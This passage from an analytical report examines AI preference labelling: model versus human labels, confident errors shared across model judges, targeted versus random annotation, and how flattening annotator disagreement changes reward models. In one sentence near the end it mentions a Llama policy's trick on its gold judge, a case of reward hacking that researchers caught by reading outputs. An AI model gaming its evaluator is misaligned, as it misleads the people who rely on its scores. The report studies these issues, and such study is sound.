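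All the reference labels on the training pairs therefore come from this reward model's preferences. In effect, RLTHF is a gold-judge experiment in which the gold judge was trained on human labels. This helps explain why RLTHF's 91.8% is so far above the accuracy of Google's reward models, which matched people's actual choices in the same kind of dialogue at most 76% of the time.

The alteration also suits RLTHF, because both treat a negative score gap as a sign of a wrong label, and the altered reference no longer included human choices that didn't fit a reward model's patterns. Xu and colleagues argue that the original labels contain many mistakes, which cluster among the pairs that RLTHF sends to people. As evidence, they report that policies trained on the altered labels had higher win rates than policies trained on the originals, 55.7% against 51.0% on the dialogues and 60.2% against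 59.4% on the summaries. Claude judged those comparisons, so the win rates don't establish that people would prefer the altered labels. The 6–7% figure therefore measures the human effort needed to match a cleaned-up reference, and real annotators would probably be less consistent.

### Confident errors that nobody checks

RLTHF can find a wrong label only if it conflicts with the rest of the data. Mistakes that come from a consistent bias, such as a preference for longer answers, will have large positive gaps because the reward model shares the bias. The method will treat them as its safest labels and train on them again. Xu and colleagues ask people to check some high-gap pairs at the start, but these make up less than 0.1% of the dataset, or at most about 160 dialogues. That check would expose a badly misaligned labeller but not a bias that affects a few percent of pairs.

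Skywork's first stage is less vulnerable because it checks the reward model against human labels, which reveals even the reward model's confident errors on human-labelled pairs. The second stage has no such check, so if the reward models agree with an existing label that is wrong, the pair stays in the training data without further review.

Several studies from 2026 suggest that such errors are common. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) compared language-model judges with "decision models", which return only probabilities for a fixed set of answers, on 5,003 judgments that people had also made. When the decision model Jev was wrong with high confidence, the other judges repeated its exact mistake 96.0% of the time, compared with 50.3% if their errors had been independent. For a second decision model, the figures were 86.5% and 47.9%. More expensive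 judges repeated the same errors. Passing uncertain cases from a decision model to one of the cheaper judges beat the best single judge by at most 2.7 points, even with confidence thresholds chosen in hindsight.

Some of these shared errors may come from faults in the human labels or from rating conventions the judges never saw. Either way, a developer who sends only low-confidence cases to people won't find out.

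Confidence is more useful when there is a clear right answer and a stronger judge to ask. In *JEV-as-a-Judge*, Li, Miao and colleagues (2026) accepted Jev's confident verdicts and sent the other 31% of 1,610 preference pairs to GPT-6 Astra. The combination was 0.9 points more accurate than GPT-6 alone and cost 41% as much. But 12% to 21% of Jev's errors on preference pairs, and 25% to 41% of GPT-6's, were made with at least 90% confidence. Jev's confidence was also less informative when the wrong answer was more elaborately written. In those pairs, a randomly chosen error had lower confidence than a randomly chosen correct verdict 76% of the time, compared with 84% when the two answers matched in style.

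Training on model labels can make a classifier's errors harder to catch. Hakimi, Hirlimann and colleagues (2026), in *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?*, trained classifiers to detect hostility towards immigrants in German TikTok comments. With human labels, 2% to 14% of the classifiers' errors had a confidence above 90%. With a larger set of labels from GPT-5.2, the share was 11% to 30%, and with labels from Qwen3.5 it was 21% to 39%. The classifiers trained on GPT-5.2's labels were more accurate overall in three of four cases, but a review of low-confidence predictions would miss a larger share of their errors.

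Asking a model how sure it is can be even worse. In *Decomposing LLM-Judge Uncertainty to Target Expert Labels*, Lail (2026) had GPT-5.6 Terra predict rolls of loaded dice from written descriptions. Its stated confidence averaged 91 out of 100 when the description gave no information, and 15 when the description let it predict almost perfectly.

### Targeted against random human labels

Hakimi and colleagues also tested whether selecting comments for labelling works better than picking them at random. They tried four selection rules, two based on the classifier's uncertainty and two on variety, with up to 530 human or model labels. None reliably beat random selection. A model had already removed irrelevant comments, which may have reduced the benefit of selection.

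*RANDOM IS HARD TO BEAT* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reached a similar result for policies trained with DPO on their own fresh answers. Choosing pairs by the policy's uncertainty and the size of its preference took about 20 times as long as choosing randomly and did not consistently raise win rates, though it prevented some runs with a small Gemma model from losing general ability. This is only indirect evidence about RLTHF, because models supplied all the labels and the method looked for informative pairs rather than wrong labels.

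Targeting human labels can work well for measurement. *Optimal Expert Annotation for Evaluating Sequential Decision Policies from Text Records* (2026) reports that, on votes from the comparison site Arena, adaptive selection needed 37% to 48% fewer human labels than random selection to produce an equally precise estimate.

It also matters why a pair looks uncertain. The model may lack information about what people think, or people may disagree among themselves, in which case another label adds little. Lail separated these two kinds of uncertainty on 3,113 sentence pairs, each labelled by 100 people. When the budget covered expert labels for a tenth of the pairs, choosing those where the model most lacked information removed 83% more error than choosing by total uncertainty. But picking the pairs with the fewest existing labels did almost as well.

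A developer can guard against confident errors by reserving part of the budget for checking a random sample of the labels that look safe. Imagine 10,000 model labels, of which 8,000 look safe but include 400 errors, and 2,000 look doubtful and include 800. If people check 600 of the doubtful labels, they will correct about 240 errors but learn nothing about the 400 among the safe-looking labels. If they instead check 450 doubtful labels and 150 safe-looking ones, they will correct about 50 fewer errors, but they will probably find seven or eight among the safe-looking labels. That is enough to show that hundreds remain, and perhaps what those errors have in common.

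## Questions on which human annotators disagree

Skywork's annotators favoured uncontroversial questions and discarded any pair they couldn't decide. Many pipelines also remove disagreement as noise. But people may disagree about a joke, a piece of advice or an insult because they want different things, in which case no single label is correct. A model labeller can hide such disagreement, although developers already lost much of it when people did the labelling.

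### A 6-to-4 split and a 10-to-0 split

Suppose someone asks a chatbot whether their first novel is good enough to publish, and ten people rank three candidate answers: one blunt, one tactful and one evasive. Six put blunt first, tactful second and evasive last. The other four put tactful first, evasive second and blunt last.

| Comparison | Votes | Label after a majority vote |
|---|---|---|
| Blunt against tactful | 6 to 4 | Blunt wins |
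| Blunt against evasive | 6 to 4 | Blunt wins |
| Tactful against evasive | 10 to 0 | Tactful wins |

A narrow majority and a unanimous vote each become one training pair with a chosen and a rejected answer, so the Bradley-Terry loss treats them the same way. If the developer kept all ten votes, training on a 6-to-4 pair alone would lead the evaluator to a score gap of only about 0.4, while training on a 10-to-0 pair would keep widening the gap.

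Flattening the votes can also change which answer ranks first. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) surveys research that treats reward modelling as a voting system. With enough votes and a flexible enough evaluator, Bradley-Terry training ranks answers by their average share of the vote against the other candidates (the Borda rule). In this example, the tactful answer averages 70%, the blunt one 60% and the evasive one 20%. Training on majority labels instead ranks answers by how many contests they win (the Copeland rule), which puts the blunt answer first, although four of the ten people like it least. According to Halpern and colleagues, many prominent developers flatten votes this way on purpose.

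A labeller that always gives the majority view has the same effect as a majority vote. If ten similar pairs each had a single human label, about four of the labels would favour the tactful answer over the blunt one, and the evaluator would learn that people are divided. A consistent labeller would favour the blunt answer all ten times. Google's fractional labels would help only if the labeller's uncertainty happened to match the division among people.

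Keeping every vote also introduces bias. The Borda rule favors answers that few people object to, which may be bland. It is also sensitive to near-copies, which language models produce in large numbers. Adding three rewordings of the tactful answer to the candidates would lower its average from 70% to 58%, because it would tie with each of them. The blunt answer would stay at 60% and come first again.

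### Infinity-Chat: 25 people for every item

Most preference datasets have too few labels per item to show how people disagree. *Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai et al., 2025) presents Infinity-Chat, a collection of 26,070 real requests with no single right answer, such as writing a motto for a social media page. For 50 of the requests, 25 people rated each of 15 varied model answers from 1 to 5. Ten pairs of answers per request also received 25 labels each, recording which answer people preferred and how strongly, for a total of 31,250 human labels. On some pairs, the labels were spread almost evenly across all the options.

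The team then measured how closely three kinds of model score correlated with the average human judgement. They used scores from six leading reward models, scores from GPT-4o and Prometheus acting as judges, and the probability that each of 56 language models gave to the text of an answer. A correlation of 1 means a perfect match, and 0 means no relationship. The team repeated the comparison on the items where people disagreed most. The table shows four of the models, and the text below it explains how the last column was calculated.

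| Source of scores | All 750 answers | 75 most disputed answers | All 500 pairs | 325 most disputed pairs | Expected for those 325 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tülu 3 reward model, 8B | 0.46 | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.17 | 0.22 |
| Skywork reward model, 27B | 0.39 | 0.18 | 0.16 | 0.00 | 0.08 |
| GPT-4o as judge | 0.43 | 0.38 | 0.24 | 0.03 | 0.12 |
| Qwen2.5-72B, text probability | 0.38 | −0.03 | 0.42 | 0.28 | 0.23 |

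Jiang and colleagues conclude that models match human judgement less well where people disagree. They argue this matters in training because a reward model may give clearly different scores to two answers that people like equally on average, so the policy learns to treat one as better.

The argument is plausible, but part of the drop comes from the way the team selected disputed pairs. If $C_1$ and $C_2$ count the people who prefer each answer and $C_{\text{tie}}$ those who prefer neither, the measure of disagreement is

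$$1 - \frac{\max(C_1, C_2) + \tfrac{1}{2}C_{\text{tie}}}{C_{\text{total}}} = \frac{1}{2} - \frac{|C_1 - C_2|}{2\,C_{\text{total}}}$$

The right-hand side is the same formula rearranged, and it depends only on the winning margin. A pair that all 25 people call equal therefore counts as slightly more disputed than one they split 13 to 12. The selected pairs are simply those with the smallest margins, and a correlation shrinks when one of the two quantities hardly varies. If the spread of human scores falls to a fraction $k$ of its original size, a correlation $r$ becomes about

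$$r' = \frac{k\,r}{\sqrt{1 - r^2 + k^2 r^2}}$$

The last column of the table assumes that the margins follow a bell curve around zero, which would give the 325 closest pairs about half the original spread ($k$ = 0.51). The two reward models and GPT-4o did somewhat worse than predicted, and Qwen did slightly better. With 325 pairs, each correlation is uncertain by about ±0.11, so none of these differences is clear. The figures for the 75 most disputed answers are even less certain.

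The low correlations across the whole set are better evidence of a problem. None of the six reward models exceeded a correlation of 0.46 on single answers or 0.40 on pairs, and the lowest correlations were 0.08 and 0.05. All six had ranked near the top of RewardBench, so a good benchmark score didn't mean that a model could predict what people like in a motto or a story. The study compared the models only with average ratings, so it doesn't test whether a model could predict how annotators would split.

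The paper is better known for reporting that different models give very similar answers to open-ended requests. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) disputes several parts of this claim. It found that models' metaphors about time do not fall into the two clusters the original paper described, that a stricter comparison left a smaller effect, and that changing the prompt reliably increased variety. It leaves open whether the effect is real, and it does not examine the human ratings.

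### Do models agree with each other more than people do?

In *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*, Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025) compared people and models on 720 pairs of answers from Anthropic's dialogues, half about helpfulness and half about harmlessness. Thirty-three graduate students labelled the answers, two per pair. The researchers measured agreement with weighted kappa, which penalises large disagreements more than small ones. Agreement between students was 0.48 when they scored single answers and 0.43 when they said which answer was better and by how much. Agreement between language models was above 0.8 for all but one comparison, where it was 0.75.

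This is a large difference, but each model's label in that test depended on which answer it assigned a higher probability as text, not on a verdict it gave when asked. The agreement may therefore show only that models trained on similar text assign similar probabilities to the same sentences. Three of the five comparisons were also between two versions of the same model. When Dsouza and Kovatchev asked four of the models for verdicts, three had a correlation of only 0.20 to 0.25 with the human labels, and the smallest had none. No model in the study had more than 8 billion parameters.

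*JudgeProfile* (Cao, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a newer and much larger study, found more variety among model judges. It had 21 judges compare 50,013 pairs of answers from 17 public sources. Two judges agreed on 74.0% of pairs on average, about as often as the human annotators in Google's summarisation data agreed. This counts against the idea that strong judges all have the same preferences, but it doesn't show that models are as varied as people, because the datasets differ.

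*Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs* (Ali, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) cites a survey in which the preferences of 15,000 people in five countries varied much more than those of 21 models. Two model judges may therefore disagree about many answers and still both miss views common outside the groups whose writing and ratings they were trained on.

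### Whose ratings count, and how developers combine them

Ali and colleagues then tested whether such differences between people carry over to a trained model. They recruited 1,095 people in the United States and Germany to rate 1,761 model answers to gender-related prompts. About three people rated each answer on a five-point scale for toxicity, emotional awareness, sensitivity, stereotypical bias and helpfulness. Raters of the same answer disagreed in 85% of cases.

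Some of the disagreement was related to demographics. Men rated the answers 18% less toxic than women did. Conservatives rated them 27% more emotionally aware than liberals did, and Black participants rated them 44% more emotionally aware than White participants did. These figures come from a regression for ordered ratings, so they probably describe the odds of a higher rating, not points on the scale. People within each group also disagreed a lot. On toxicity, Krippendorff's alpha was between 0.33 and 0.44 in every group, so knowing someone's group does little to predict how they will rate a particular answer.

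The team then used DPO to train seven models of 1 to 14 billion parameters on one group's feedback at a time. Models trained on women's ratings scored about 3.5 percentage points lower on toxicity than those trained on men's. Models trained on liberals' ratings scored about 5 points higher on emotional awareness than those trained on conservatives', and the difference was similar between models trained on White participants' ratings and those trained on Black participants', with the former scoring higher.

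These results are hard to interpret because GPT-4o-mini gave the scores. It had matched human experts on 85% of a validation sample, but it applied one standard of emotional awareness to models that had learned different standards. A model trained on Black participants' ratings might well score higher if Black participants were the judges. The experiment shows that the source of the feedback changes the model, but it can't show which group's feedback made the model better.

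The way the team combined conflicting ratings had a larger effect:

| Treatment of conflicting ratings | Reduction in toxicity score |
|---|---|
| Keep every rating | 0.242 |
| Average the ratings | 0.229 |
| Take the majority rating | 0.158 |
| Use one rater's answer | 0.146 |
| Keep only answers on which all raters agree | 0.039 |

Keeping every rating reduced toxicity 53% more than taking the majority. But it also provides 5,475 labels for the 1,761 answers, while requiring full agreement leaves only about 260 answers to learn from. Comparing averaging with majority voting is fairer, because both give at most one label per answer, and averaging still did 45% better. But with three raters and five options, many answers have no majority rating, so this result also depends on how the team handled them.

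Coarser scales also weakened the training. Reducing the five-point ratings to three points lowered the effect from 0.242 to 0.225, and reducing them to two lowered it to 0.198. A coarser scale gives a mild objection and a strong one the same label, much as recording only the winner makes a 6-to-4 vote look the same as a 10-to-0 vote. Developers can avoid both losses by recording more than the winner, whether people or models do the labelling.

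### What people at a distance may miss

A question can have different good answers in different places. *Hidden Consensus* (Chua, Lee and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of Malaysia's independence, which can mean 1957, when the Federation of Malaya became independent, or 1963, when Malaysia was formed. In the study, 20 Malaysians judged model answers to 107 prompts based on local online discussions. For each prompt, three of them marked each of three answers as acceptable or not. At least two answers had majority approval for 79% of the prompts, so choosing a single best answer would discard at least one that most raters accepted.

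That figure is weaker evidence for local perspectives than it may seem. Participants accepted 65% of all the answers they saw. If they had accepted answers at random at that rate, about 80% of the prompts would still have had two or more answers with majority approval. The result shows that people will accept several answers when a study lets them, which a forced choice hides. The evidence that the discarded answers reflect local views is in the participants' written reasons, which are harder to count.

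In the AltRA-Test, some models passed overall but narrowly failed within one demographic group, which is better evidence that pooling can hide a group's judgements.

Opinions can also change after a labelling model's training ends. Ali and colleagues argue that safety judgements shift over time and that developers should keep reassessing them, but they did not measure any shift. GPT-4's 2024 labels for WildGuard were still in use in 2026. Human labels can become outdated too, and researchers still use the comparisons that Anthropic collected in 2022. Researchers could measure the problem by having people relabel a sample of old items and counting how many verdicts change.

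People may also notice problems that the labelling task didn't ask about. Researchers found both the Llama policy's trick on the gold judge and the false scores in UltraFeedback by reading the answers, although GPT-4's critiques had also marked the UltraFeedback answers as bad. Two examples don't show how often people catch or miss such problems.

The last concern is that nobody is answerable for a model's label. A developer can ask an annotator to explain a choice, and the annotator can reconsider or refuse the task. A model can also produce reasons, but it can't take responsibility for a label. Better accuracy would not resolve this concern, because it is about legitimacy. But crowd workers are usually anonymous to anyone outside the project, and few datasets offer a way to contact them. The developer is responsible for the labels in either case, and can act on that responsibility only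 if the dataset records where each label came from.

### The case for model labels

Defenders of model labels can reply that this comparison assumes people are more consistent than they are. Dsouza and Kovatchev had the same students judge the same pairs of answers twice, once by scoring each answer and once by choosing between them. The two judgements matched only 60% of the time. Most mismatches involved a tie in one format, but students preferred opposite answers in 12% of cases. The pairs that caused strong disagreement between students also varied by format, with only 25% overlap between the two sets. If a dispute disappears when the format changes, it may not reflect a lasting difference in values. However, the study had only two raters per item, which is too few to be sure, and models are inconsistent too, as GPT-4's two sets of scores for UltraFeedback showed.

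Style influences people as well. In Google's experiment, length explained much of the preference for the trained policies' summaries. Tencent's raters preferred a policy even though they found fewer of its answers satisfactory. A confident tone seems likely to have a similar effect, but neither team tested this.

The people in these studies are also a narrow group. Infinity-Chat's raters all had English as their first language, at least a high-school education and an approval rate of 99% or more on the platform Prolific. Dsouza and Kovatchev's annotators were all taking the same computer science course, and UltraFeedback's check used three students. Ali and colleagues tried harder to balance their sample, but conservatives, older people and gender minorities were still under-represented. Replacing three students with a model trained on the writing of millions of people may not reduce the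 range of views.

Some human labels also reflect a model's judgement, because annotators such as Skywork's can consult models and may defer to them. A developer who pays more for human labels may therefore still get some of the same model judgements.

Cost also limits how much disagreement anyone can record. Collecting 25 human votes on one pair of answers for each of UltraFeedback's 63,967 instructions would cost about $2.1 million (about 1.6 million votes at the $1.30 per comparison that Banerjee and colleagues assumed). A labeller could instead estimate what share of people would prefer each answer in a pair, and the evaluator could train on those estimates.

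It is unclear whether models can estimate such shares well. Dsouza and Kovatchev asked their models how hard each item would be to judge, and the models' ratings did not correlate with how much people disagreed. Those models were small, and rating difficulty is different from predicting votes. But Lail's dice test is a reason to distrust the percentages that even a much stronger model states. Infinity-Chat has 25 votes per pair, which would allow a direct test.

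JudgeProfile offers another way to represent different groups. Cao and colleagues had their judges compare answers on 87 attributes, such as clarity and level of detail. After excluding two judges with severe position bias, the team found that when two judges chose different winners overall, they still agreed on 85.9% of the attribute comparisons. For example, 19 judges split 11 to 8 over two home-workout plans, differing on whether specificity or insight mattered more. All 19 found plan B more specific, and all 18 with consistent verdicts on insight found plan A more insightful.

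Seven people who judged 23 selected cases showed the same pattern, with 92.3% agreement on attributes and 62.1% overall. This small sample suggests that at least some human disagreement reflects different priorities, not just careless labelling. Human judges may still disagree among themselves about facts, and so may model judges. When model judges chose different winners, they agreed on which answer was more factually accurate only 64.2% of the time.

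Cao and colleagues use this separation to change a judge's priorities without retraining it. They predict the overall choice from the attribute comparisons:

$$P(A) = \sigma\Big(b + \sum_k w_k d_k\Big)$$

Here $d_k$ is positive if answer A has more of attribute $k$ and negative if B does, $w_k$ is the weight of that attribute, and $b$ is a constant. Suppose A is more insightful ($d$ = 1), B is more specific ($d$ = −1), and $b$ is zero. With a weight of 1 on insight and 0.5 on specificity, the probability of choosing A is 62%. Swapping the weights lowers it to 38%, although the differences between the answers are the same.

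Fitting new weights to each dataset's labels raised the judges' average agreement with those labels from 66.5% to 72.0%. With 256 labels per dataset, this worked better than fine-tuning for all four judges tested, but fine-tuning did better for three of them with all the training labels. Some datasets had labels from models or benchmarks, so the gain does not measure only agreement with people.

A developer could use the same method to fit separate weights for different communities, with perhaps a few hundred human labels from each. Cao and colleagues fitted weights to datasets, not to groups of people, so nobody yet knows how well this would work. The weights also couldn't reflect any concern that the 87 attributes leave out. If two communities' weights favoured different answers, the developer would still have to choose one community's weights or combine them with a voting rule.
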